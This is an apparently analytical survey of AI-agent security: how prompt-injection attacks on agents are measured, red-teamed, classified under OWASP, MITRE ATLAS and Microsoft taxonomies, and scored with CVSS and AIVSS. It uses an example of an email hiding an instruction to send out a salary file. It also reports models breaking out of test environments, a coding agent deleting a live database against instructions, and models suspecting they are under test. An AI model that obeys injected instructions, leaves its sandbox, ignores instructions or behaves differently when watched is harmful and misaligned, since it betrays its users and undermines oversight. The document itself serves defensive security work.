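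Baek and colleagues also mapped what researchers have tested. Of the 22 attack studies they examined, 16 attacked single agents and six attacked groups of agents. Only seven tested a defence. Most of the attacks went through prompts, memory or tools, and few concerned human oversight or compromises that persist across sessions. Ten of the 11 benchmarks came from the same studies.

Baek and colleagues left out every study without public materials, and they warn against concluding from these counts that the whole field has neglected a topic. Still, ten of the 11 benchmarks are for single agents, so a company that runs several agents together has far fewer ready-made tests to choose from.

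### What counts as a successful attack

Two teams can run the same attack on the same agent and report very different success rates because they count different things as success. Baek and colleagues propose distinguishing three levels. In a model compromise, hostile text changes the model's response. In an agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan, stored state or choice of action. System impact means the attack has caused an unauthorised or harmful change that someone can verify.

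A stranger's email might contain an instruction for the assistant to find the salary file and send it to an outside address. If the assistant's email summary includes a sentence the attacker wanted in it, the attack has changed the model's response. If the model generates a call to send the file, the attack has changed the agent's action, even if the harness blocks the call. The attack has an impact on the system only if the file leaves the company. If the company then blocks mail to unknown addresses, leaks might drop to zero while the number of attempts to send the file stays the same. A report needs both counts to show that the block works and that the model is still as easy to hijack as before.

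*Render Before Reading* reports AgentDojo results using two measures. The strict measure counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details. The relaxed measure also counts attempts with wrong details, such as a transfer to a mistyped account.

Differences like these may explain much of the spread in published success rates. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) collects rates from 24 to 98 per cent. The 24 per cent is for a GPT-4 agent on InjecAgent, an early benchmark of indirect injection. The 98 per cent is the share of attempts in which an attack called GhostWriter got malicious text into the agent's memory. GhostWriter led to a harmful action only 60 per cent of the time. That is still far above 24 per cent, but the agents and the kind of attack also differed.

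### Automated red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its flaws. In automated red teaming, a program, usually a language model, writes the attacks, so it can find wordings that no existing list includes. *AutoDojo* uses this method to generate new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks. The PIGuard filter had stopped every standard attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against the same setup in 8.2 per cent of cases.

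OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack its other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the average success rate was 3.77 per cent, about 75 times as high. A company that tests its agent only by typing into the chat window could therefore greatly underestimate how vulnerable it is.

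Large developers can train their own attackers, but most companies that use agents can't. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, offer a method that needs only a basic description of the agent. "Black-box" means that the tester has no access to the source code or internal records. The method has four steps:

1. A generator writes 120 hostile conversations, most of them three to five turns long, for each of seven areas of risk: governance, output quality, tool misuse, privacy, reliability, agent behaviour and access control.
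2. A program holds these conversations with the agent and records what it does.
3. GPT-4o marks each record against five to seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent disclosed personal data without authorisation. The score is the share of criteria that the agent violated.
4. People review the records that scored above 0.6. Findings they confirm get 10 per cent more weight.

Kumar and colleagues tried this on a restaurant receptionist, a single agent with five tools, and on a stock adviser of three agents. They ran each with four models, all small or older by now. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average risk was 29.5 for the receptionist and 40.5 for the stock adviser. Both scored 56.25 for governance risk, which here means pursuing a measurable target at the expense of what the owner wanted. For privacy risk, the receptionist scored 37.5 and the stock adviser 65.

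A privacy score of 65 means roughly that the agent violated 65 per cent of the criteria on average, with the bonus for confirmed findings added, not that 65 per cent of the attacks obtained private data. If a scenario drew no worrying response from a GPT-4 agent that had strong safety instructions, Kumar and colleagues replaced it. This is a sensible way to find flaws because it removes weak attacks, but it also raises the scores, so they can't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

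The stock adviser averaged only 11.25 for access control, partly because two of the four models scored zero. One of those two, Kimi K2, had crashed during the test, and without that run the average would be 15. An automated test needs to record unfinished runs separately, or an agent that crashes will look secure.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the design of an agent matters more than the choice of model. Their evidence is thin because the two systems they tested differ in purpose, tools and underlying framework as well as in the number of agents, so the experiment can't show which difference raised the risk. The model also clearly mattered in some areas. The stock adviser averaged 46.25 for agent behaviour but reached 85 with GPT-4.1-nano.

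Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find flaws that show up only in the code, and that they didn't test whether common defences would stop the attacks. They also attacked the receptionist entirely through its chat window. With the email assistant, the employee types in the chat window, but a stranger's instructions would arrive in the mailbox, so the company would have to adapt the method to put hostile text there.

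Automated attacks can also cause damage if the test environment isn't sealed off. Siddik discusses two disclosures from 2026. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models got from a test environment onto the public internet and into real organisations' systems, although their instructions had described the environment as an offline simulation. Siddik recommends listing the tools, credentials and network routes available to the agent, checking those routes before the test starts, and deciding who can stop it. A test copy of the email assistant should have fake files, temporary tokens and a mail tool that delivers only to a test mailbox.

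### Human red teaming

Human testers can use knowledge that an automated attack generator lacks. A tester who knows that the finance team pays invoices on Fridays might send a hostile email that afternoon, disguised as a late bill. Human testers can also test the employees, for instance by checking whether they read a warning before approving an action. Human testing is expensive and hard to repeat, since another team would try different things.

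Public competitions deal with the cost by attracting many attackers at once. Baek and colleagues list one that produced 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the security-testing company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI security institutes analysed a large competition devoted to indirect prompt injection (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026). Developers can also reuse attacks from a competition on new models, although the attacks become less effective as models improve. Outsiders are unlikely to know much about a particular office, so a company still needs its own testers for attacks that depend on such knowledge.

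### Results for recent models

Published attack success rates for recent models range from zero to about 90%, and most come from the models' developers. Two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, report figures for Anthropic's models, as does VentureBeat. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models as agents that control physical devices.

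| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, 63% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Restricted coding environment | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% with one attempt, 78.6% with 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
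| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 2.0% with 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% on average |
| GPT-6 models, November 2026 | Indirect injection, physical devices | 82% to 91% |

Anthropic's models are getting harder to attack. Opus 5 scored 2.0 per cent on the benchmark where its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had scored 5.5. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model up to then on the external test of indirect injection. But the two results for Opus 4.6 were zero and nearly 80 per cent. A buyer who saw only the coding result would learn nothing useful about an agent that operates a screen.

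The figures for physical devices are alarming but probably rest on few cases, since the lowest and highest rates, 81.82 and 90.91 per cent, are what nine and ten successes out of 11 would give. Even so, nine out of 11 would be very unlikely to occur by chance if the true rate were a few per cent. Across all the kinds of risk in the study, unsafe outcomes for GPT-6 Astra rose from 72 per cent at low reasoning effort to 94 per cent at high effort.

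### How much a clean result proves

An agent that resists every attack in AgentDojo's 629 original cases could still have a true attack success rate above zero. If every case were an independent trial with the same chance *p* of a successful attack, the chance of seeing no successful attacks would be (1 − *p*)^629. The 95 per cent upper bound is the largest *p* for which that chance is at least 5 per cent. It is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, here 3/629, or 0.48 per cent.

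Even a rate this low matters, because attackers can try many times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Over 100 attempts, that chance is 63 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent, and 38 per cent when *p* is 0.48 per cent. So an agent with a perfect score on 629 cases could still be compromised by more than a third of attackers who each send 100 emails. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1 per cent, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack. The zero for Opus 5 covered only 129 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3 per cent if each counts as one trial.

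The real uncertainty is larger, because the 629 cases aren't independent. AgentDojo makes them by combining 97 tasks with 27 goals. An agent that refuses to email a security code while counting appointments will probably also refuse while summarising a document, so the tester learns much less from the 40 cases that share this goal than from 40 unrelated ones. If the outcome depended only on the goal, there would be just 27 trials, and the upper bound would be about 11 per cent. The correct bound is probably between 0.48 and 11 per cent. A typical run also uses the same standard attack message in every case, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the agent would resist other wordings.

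Treating repeated attempts as independent can exaggerate the risk. The success rate for a single attempt on Opus 4.5 was 4.7 per cent. If attempts were independent, it would rise to 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 per cent. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeeded in five scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 95, the success rate would stay at 5 per cent however many attempts were made. It is therefore better to measure the success rate over repeated attempts than to calculate it from the rate for a single one.

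A benchmark averages over easy and hard cases, but an attacker looks for the easy ones. The overall attack success rate against the gpt-oss model on AgentDojo was 28.5 per cent, but an attacker who knew the model's weaknesses would target the banking tasks, where the rate was 64 per cent. An attacker can also rent the same model the company uses, rehearse on it in private, and send only the email that worked best. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes allow for this by trying several attacks on each case and counting the case as a success for the attacker if any of them works.

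All these calculations also assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Help Net Security reports that outputs from Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, included suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

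The company would learn more from testing the email assistant's own weak points than from a general benchmark score. It could write a few dozen hostile emails, some aimed at the salary file and some at the saved notes, and run each one a hundred times on a sealed copy of the assistant with realistic requests from employees. It should record what the model tried to do as well as what data got out, and report the success rate of the most effective email alongside the average. That email will have ranked first partly by luck, so the company should run it another hundred times and estimate its success rate from the new runs alone.

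## Classifying a vulnerability

Suppose the company's tests confirm that a stranger's email can make the assistant send out the salary file. The security team then has to classify the flaw. Testers will use the classification to choose attacks for the company's other agents, and developers will use it to decide which part to repair. If the company or a public database counts flaws by type, the classification also affects which types look common.

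A scheme that suits one of these purposes can be poor for another. The salary file could reach the wrong person in at least three ways:

- A hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant send the file to an outsider.
- The search tool lacks a permission check and shows the file to an employee who shouldn't see it.
- The assistant misreads a request and attaches the file to a message for a client.

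Suppose an agent leaks data in three cases: it follows an instruction hidden in a hostile email, it misreads a request, and its search tool lacks a permission check. For counting harm, it helps to sort by consequence, which records all three as data leaks. For assigning repairs, it helps to sort by component. The first two cases belong together because a check on outgoing mail could stop both, while the third goes to whoever maintains the search tool. For choosing tests, it helps to sort by the attacker's method, which separates the first two cases because only the hidden instruction takes a hostile email to reproduce. Counting also requires a rule for cases that fit two categories, or some will be counted twice.

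### OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) announced its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 researchers, practitioners and technology companies. Each entry has a description, common vulnerability patterns, example attacks and steps to reduce the risk. A review board that included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the list. Fidelis Security, a vendor, calls it the fast version of OWASP's longer taxonomy, T1 to T17.

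The list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This differs from least privilege, which limits what an agent can access. If the company required employees to approve mail to outside addresses, the assistant would have less agency but the same access.

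Short descriptions leave room for argument about which entry a case belongs to. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, had to settle such arguments because they catalogued 487 publicly reported events involving agents and other autonomous systems. They wrote a rule for each category, giving the least evidence a report must contain before the category applies:

| Category | Evidence that Kumar and colleagues require |
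|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent's objective, decisions or actions |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within the privileges it has |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone abuses credentials, delegation or inherited privileges |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A plugin, package, model, MCP server or update is hostile or compromised |
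| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Code runs where it should not have been able to run |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored material affects later reasoning or tool use |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, intercepts or alters a message between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A fault spreads to other agents, sessions or workflows |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful action |
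| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent behaves harmfully or deceptively, outside what its owner intended |

OWASP also keeps an older Top 10 for applications built on language models, whether or not they act through tools. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits both lists with turning scattered research into categories that teams can test. It also says they give too little detail about how attacks appear and are hard to turn into specific controls. Cisco has a reason to find fault because it is presenting its own framework, but the email assistant example supports the criticism. A developer who sees "ASI01" on a report learns that a stranger redirected the agent, but not whether to change the model, the mail tool or the memory.

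### Attack techniques and failure modes

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. It has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer networks. The top level lists tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or getting data out. Each tactic contains techniques, the methods used to achieve that aim.

In ATLAS, the leak from the email assistant is a sequence of techniques. It starts with AML.T0051.001, which MITRE's *Indirect* defines as injecting prompts through a separate data channel that the model reads, possibly hidden from the user. It ends with AML.T0086, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", which mr-akuma's *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* lists among the techniques for tool use. A tester can turn this sequence into a test almost directly by planting an instruction and watching the mail tool. But the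 classification is somewhat ambiguous here too, because the leak of the salary file also fits AML.T0057, which MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage* describes as using prompts to make a model leak information from its connected data sources.

ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so it has no obvious place for the misread request. Kumar and colleagues found no adversary in 92 of the registry's 487 events, and 87 of those 92 did real harm. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The registry includes only what people chose to publish, so it can't be used to estimate how common such failures are in practice.

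ATLAS also changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for version 5.0.0, from September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 and 56 for version 5.1.0, two months later, and mentions a version 5.4.0 in February 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes another update in April and a move to monthly releases. A company that labels its flaws with ATLAS codes should therefore record which version it used. Otherwise, a rise in the number of flaws under a technique may only mean that MITRE added that technique.

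A more helpful change is the option to filter techniques by the maturity of their evidence. A technique labeled "feasible", for instance, has worked in research. A company with little time for testing could start with techniques that have stronger evidence.

Microsoft's taxonomy sorts by what goes wrong in the agent. The first version, from April 2025, rested largely on interviews and threat modelling. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) introduced version 2.0 in June 2026, after a year of red teaming against deployed agents. It adds seven failure modes:

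- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** an outside component carries instructions in ordinary language that change the agent's behaviour.
- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions, and another agent believes it.
- **Visual attacks on computer-use agents:** an agent that operates a screen reads instructions that a person would not notice.
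- **Session context contamination:** material planted early in a session biases later steps, though no single step looks wrong.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits the trust built into these connections, for instance through a tool's description.
- **Capability or architecture disclosure:** the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it asks for approval.

The last of these would be mostly an embarrassment in a chatbot, but in an agent it helps an attacker plan. Microsoft's testers often needed such details for their most damaging attacks, and sometimes got them just by asking.

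Microsoft would probably class the salary leak as cross-domain prompt injection, its name for indirect injection. The false note that the same email might plant would be memory poisoning. Microsoft's testers often found the two together. Bypassing human approval was the failure they exploited most consistently. Microsoft gives these frequencies only as "high" or "very high", so readers can't compare them with rates from other sources.

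These failure modes overlap as well. A poisoned tool description from a public registry is both a supply chain compromise and an abuse of MCP. Microsoft recommends the taxonomy for threat modelling, where a team asks whether each failure could happen and which control would detect or prevent it. When two failure modes cover the same problem, the team spends only a few extra minutes considering it twice.

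When several schemes share a category such as memory poisoning, they are not independent evidence for it, because their contributors overlap. Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations wrote the document that became ATLAS, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). Microsoft's red team also helped to shape the OWASP list, as Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* explains.

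### Four layers and four labels

Two research groups have tried to be more systematic. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2025), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. They started with 23 candidate types of vulnerability, merged similar ones, and assigned each remaining type to the layer of the agent where the attack starts:

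| Layer | What it does | Types of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Takes in text, files and other input | Direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, jailbreaking, adversarial perturbations (small changes to input that mislead the model) |
| Brain | Reasons, plans and keeps track of goals | Backdoors, reasoning manipulation, goal hijacking, memory poisoning |
| Action | Runs tools and code | Tool manipulation, function hijacking, code injection, sandbox escape |
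| Interaction | Communicates with other agents and shared stores | Message injection, agent impersonation, knowledge base corruption |

Hossain and colleagues describe this as a taxonomy of 13 types, but the version above, from their main table, has 15, and another table has 14. The layers are supposed to be mutually exclusive, yet the tables list memory poisoning under the brain layer, while the text describes it as an attack on the interaction layer. The assistant's false note could therefore go in either layer.

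The same difficulty affects their most striking result. They report that 66 per cent of the papers covered perception and only four papers (4.7 per cent) covered action. But their main table cites nine papers for the action types. It also lists one of the nine, AgentDojo, under prompt injection, since its attacks arrive as text and succeed through tool calls. Researchers may well have neglected the action layer, but the size of the gap depends on how one classifies an attack that enters in one layer and does its damage in another.

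Baek and colleagues avoid having to choose. They give each threat four kinds of label, which they write as T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩:

- **S, the affected surface:** the part that the attack compromises, such as reasoning, memory, tools or the supply chain.
- **B, the boundary:** where information or authority crosses between parties that should not fully trust each other, such as between an agent and a tool or between two agents.
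- **P, the violated property:** what the attack breaks, such as confidentiality, availability or the integrity of the agent's goal.
- **A, the architecture:** the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested the attack, such as a single agent or a chain.

A threat can have several labels of each kind. Baek and colleagues use this scheme to map 32 families of threats. They compare two studies of message-passing in which both attacks cross the agent-to-agent boundary, but one redirects behaviour and the other extracts private data. A scheme that labelled only boundaries would put both attacks in the same category.

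Unlike the other labels, the architecture label describes the evidence about a threat rather than the threat itself. If "chain" is missing, the reviewed studies don't report a test of the attack on a chain of agents, but a chain may still be vulnerable, so the label is useful for choosing tests. The labels don't record the order of events, which is a weakness of the whole scheme. An attack that corrupts memory and then misuses a tool gets the same labels as one that misuses a tool and then corrupts memory, although a developer might block them in different places.

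### One flaw under six schemes

The table shows how an analyst might classify the hidden instruction that makes the assistant send out the salary file.

| Scheme | Main basis for sorting | Classification of the leak |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | Prominent risks | ASI01 or ASI02, arguably ASI03 |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | Prominent risks | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure or Excessive Agency |
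| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's technique | AML.T0051.001, followed by AML.T0086 or AML.T0057 |
| Microsoft, version 2.0 | Failure in the agent | Cross-domain prompt injection, possibly goal hijacking |
| Hossain and colleagues | Layer where the attack starts | Perception: indirect prompt injection |
| Baek and colleagues | Four separate labels | Surface: reasoning and tools. Boundary: agent and tool. Properties: goal integrity, authorisation and confidentiality. Architecture: single agent |

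Only the layered taxonomy gives a single answer, but that answer is the least helpful for fixing the vulnerability. It points the developer to how the model handles input, while the practical fix, a check on outgoing mail, belongs to the action layer. Assigning the four labels takes longer, but they cover both the reasoning that went wrong and the tool that the company can restrict.

### Why the OWASP categories overlap

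Vendors explaining the agentic list have put nearly the same attack in different categories. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates ASI02 with an invoice-processing agent that an attacker tricks into emailing sensitive documents outside the company. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* illustrates ASI01 with an indirect prompt injection that extracts internal data. Both examples are reasonable, and both fit the email assistant.

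The categories overlap because they describe different parts of an attack. ASI04 (supply chain) and ASI07 (messages between agents) mostly describe how an attack gets in. ASI01 describes what happens to the agent's goal, and ASI02 describes how the agent then acts. ASI05 (code execution) and ASI08 (cascading failures) are closer to consequences. Most attacks have a way in, an effect on the agent and a consequence, so they fit several entries. If a third party hid an instruction in the description of the assistant's mail tool, the leak would count as ASI04, ASI01 and ASI02.

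Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that OWASP maps prompt injection to six of its ten ASI categories. Prompt injection has no category of its own, so nobody can tell from a tally of ASI codes how many attacks used it.

Overlap is common in the registry. Kumar and colleagues considered 451 of their records to be within the list's scope and gave them 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each. Of those records, 350 (78 per cent) had more than one code. Their method encouraged this, because they added every code that their rules supported. They also marked one code as primary in each record, so it is possible to choose a single code, but doing so requires a judgement about which part of the attack matters most.

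The overlap between categories in OWASP's list is useful for training and planning, and is arguably deliberate, since the list is meant to raise awareness. A team that meets the same attack under several headings has several chances to notice a missing control. TechRepublic, for example, describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and finally to a person trusting the result too much. But the overlap makes yearly totals hard to compare. A company's ASI01 total could fall, and look like an improvement, only because a new analyst prefers ASI02. Kumar and colleagues use the codes as a search index and warn against reading the totals as a measure of how common each risk is.

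A company also can't use an ASI code directly in AIVSS, OWASP's draft scoring system, because AIVSS has a different list of ten core risks. Someone has to match the two lists first, and each overlapping category makes that harder.

### Votes and incidents in the 2026 LLM Top 10

For the older list, OWASP tried to check expert opinion against incidents. The 2026 edition appeared in August, and two of the project's leaders describe the method. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, began with 20 candidate risks. About 29 practitioners scored each one for importance. Separately, three language models sorted 6,639 incidents from public databases into the same 20 categories or marked them as out of scope. A statistical model then adjusted the counts for the classifiers' estimated errors. After putting both results on a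 common scale, Lambros and Wilson combined them:

**combined score = 0.75 × expert vote + 0.25 × incident data**

They repeated the calculation 16,000 times with different plausible values to see how much each risk's position could change. For three risks, the incident data was too poor to use, so their positions are based only on the vote.

The two sources agreed only weakly. Lambros and Wilson measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for as much as chance would produce. They got 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be no better than chance. These are the five largest differences:

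| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 |
| Exploitation of MCP tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 |

Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low in the incident data because deployed systems defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed and become public. The choice of databases may matter more, because about 95 per cent of the incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which would seldom include a case such as an assistant obeying a stranger's email. The high rank of misinformation is also doubtful, because it depends on reports of AI-related harm, and nobody had measured how often the models classified those reports correctly.

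Errors in classification also affected the counts. When the models classified an incident as prompt injection, they were right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for weaknesses in vector stores (databases that let a model search by meaning) and 31 per cent for the exposure of hidden instructions. The last figure was low partly because attackers often extract hidden instructions to write a better injection, so one incident fits both categories.

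The published list starts with Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure. Excessive Agency rose from sixth in 2025 to third, ahead of Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning. The remaining five are Unbounded Consumption, Misinformation, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling. Lambros and Wilson found too little evidence to rank the last four, although the published list does.

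For agents, the omissions matter more than the order. The experts ranked persistent memory poisoning fourth out of 20, but the working group left it and the exploitation of MCP tools out of the published ten. A company that used only the LLM list could easily overlook the assistant's saved notes, which have their own category in the agentic list, ASI06.

### Whether people choose the same label

The obvious test of a classification is to give two people the same cases and compare their answers. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who both choose the commonest category most of the time will agree often by luck. Kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

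**κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)**

Three studies report such a comparison:

| Study | What two people classified | Categories | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* | 100 security advisories | OWASP LLM Top 10, 2025 | 0.76 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 15 research papers | Their own types of vulnerability | 0.88 |
| *Agents of Chaos* | 159 attacks that both people had identified | The study's own classes of attack | 0.75 |

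These values are fairly high, but they come from favourable conditions. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, both annotators were co-authors and worked from detailed instructions. Security staff at two different companies, with only the OWASP document to guide them, would probably agree less. The result from Hossain and colleagues is based on so few papers that one more disagreement would lower the raw agreement by almost seven percentage points.

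None of the three studies tested the Agentic Top 10. Kumar and colleagues had a second person review all 487 registry records, but that reviewer could see the existing labels, so they rightly report no agreement figure. The closest evidence comes from Lambros and Wilson, who used the LLM taxonomy to classify 46 agent incidents collected by another OWASP group. They reproduced only 26 per cent of the existing labels.

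*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, has the most informative results because its two coders had to find the attacks as well as classify them. One recorded 280 attacks and the other 251. Together they listed 367 different attacks, but only 164 appeared on both lists. They chose the same class for 125 of the 159 shared attacks with complete labels (79 per cent), but those 125 are only about a third of the 367. The lists differed partly because one coder split an attack into several records where the other kept it as one.

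The coders also agreed much less about where a safeguard should apply (41 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.37) than about the class of attack. So two people may well agree that a vulnerability is a prompt injection but send it to different teams to fix.

Resolving the disagreement over what counts as one attack requires a separate rule, because clearer category definitions would not settle it. Kumar and colleagues, for example, merge all reports of the same event. They count a later campaign that exploits a vulnerability separately only if the campaign has its own source and raises its own question of real harm. The company needs a similar rule for the email that both leaks the salary file and plants a false note. Counting by cause would give one vulnerability, but two linked records would be more useful for repair because the leak and the note need separate fixes.

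## Scoring how severe a vulnerability is

Companies that don't have time to fix every flaw must choose which to fix first, and most start from a severity score. For the email assistant, the security team might need to rank the leak of the salary file, the false note in memory and a search tool that skips a permission check. CVSS, the standard method, scores flaws in any kind of software. AIVSS, OWASP's draft system, adjusts the CVSS score for what the agent can do.

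### What CVSS 4.0 measures

CVSS belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit. An analyst scores a flaw by choosing values for eleven Base metrics, five for how hard the attack is and six for the harm it does.

| Base metric | What the analyst decides | The leak from the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Whether the attacker can work over a network or has to be closer | Network |
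| Attack Complexity | Whether the attacker has to get past a defence | Low |
| Attack Requirements | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | Arguable, since the attack works only some of the time |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None |
| User Interaction | Whether a user has to do something | Passive: the employee uses the assistant as usual |
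| Vulnerable system (three metrics) | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | High for confidentiality, if the files count as part of this system |
| Subsequent systems (three metrics) | The same three losses elsewhere | High for confidentiality, if the files count as a separate system |

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) specification defines the vulnerable system as the one with the flaw. A subsequent system is anything else the flaw harms, including other software and human safety. This division is useful for agents because much of the harm they cause happens in systems they reach through tools, but the boundary is hard to draw. An analyst could treat the assistant and the file store as one system or two, and the score may depend on that choice. The calculations below therefore assume a CVSS score of 7.0 for the leak.

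*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes how the score is calculated. The calculator sorts similar combinations of metric values into groups rather than adding the values together. A table gives the score of the most severe combination in each group, and the calculator subtracts a correction if the actual combination is milder. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

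FIRST's *cvss v40 user guide* (2023) warns that a Base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The score doesn't change with an organisation's defences or with whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. CVSS's Threat and Environmental metrics account for those differences, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends using them. For example, a company could record that confidentiality matters more than usual for its payroll files.

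Many organisations probably won't do this. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys says in SC Magazine's *CVSS 4.0 keys-in on threat intelligence metrics and OT, ICS and IoT* that the extra metrics require an up-to-date list of the organisation's systems, information about current attacks, and staff to enter both. Without them, an organisation uses the supplier's score. NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, publishes Base scores but leaves the environmental part to users.

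Even the full set of CVSS metrics captures some properties of agents poorly. Attack Requirements has only two values, so an attack that works half the time can get the same rating as one that works once in a thousand attempts. No metric records how long a false note stays in an agent's memory or how many later decisions it affects. An approval step changes the User Interaction rating from Passive to Active, but CVSS has no general measure of how much an agent may do on its own.

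### The AIVSS formula

OWASP designed AIVSS to fill this gap. The latest draft, version 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent can make an ordinary flaw more damaging. In OWASP's example, an SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0 is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, understand the results and email them to a competitor.

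The analyst gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The last column applies them to the email assistant.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
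| Language | Accepts only structured input | Uses natural language to look things up | Natural language directly drives plans and tools | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
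| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 1 |
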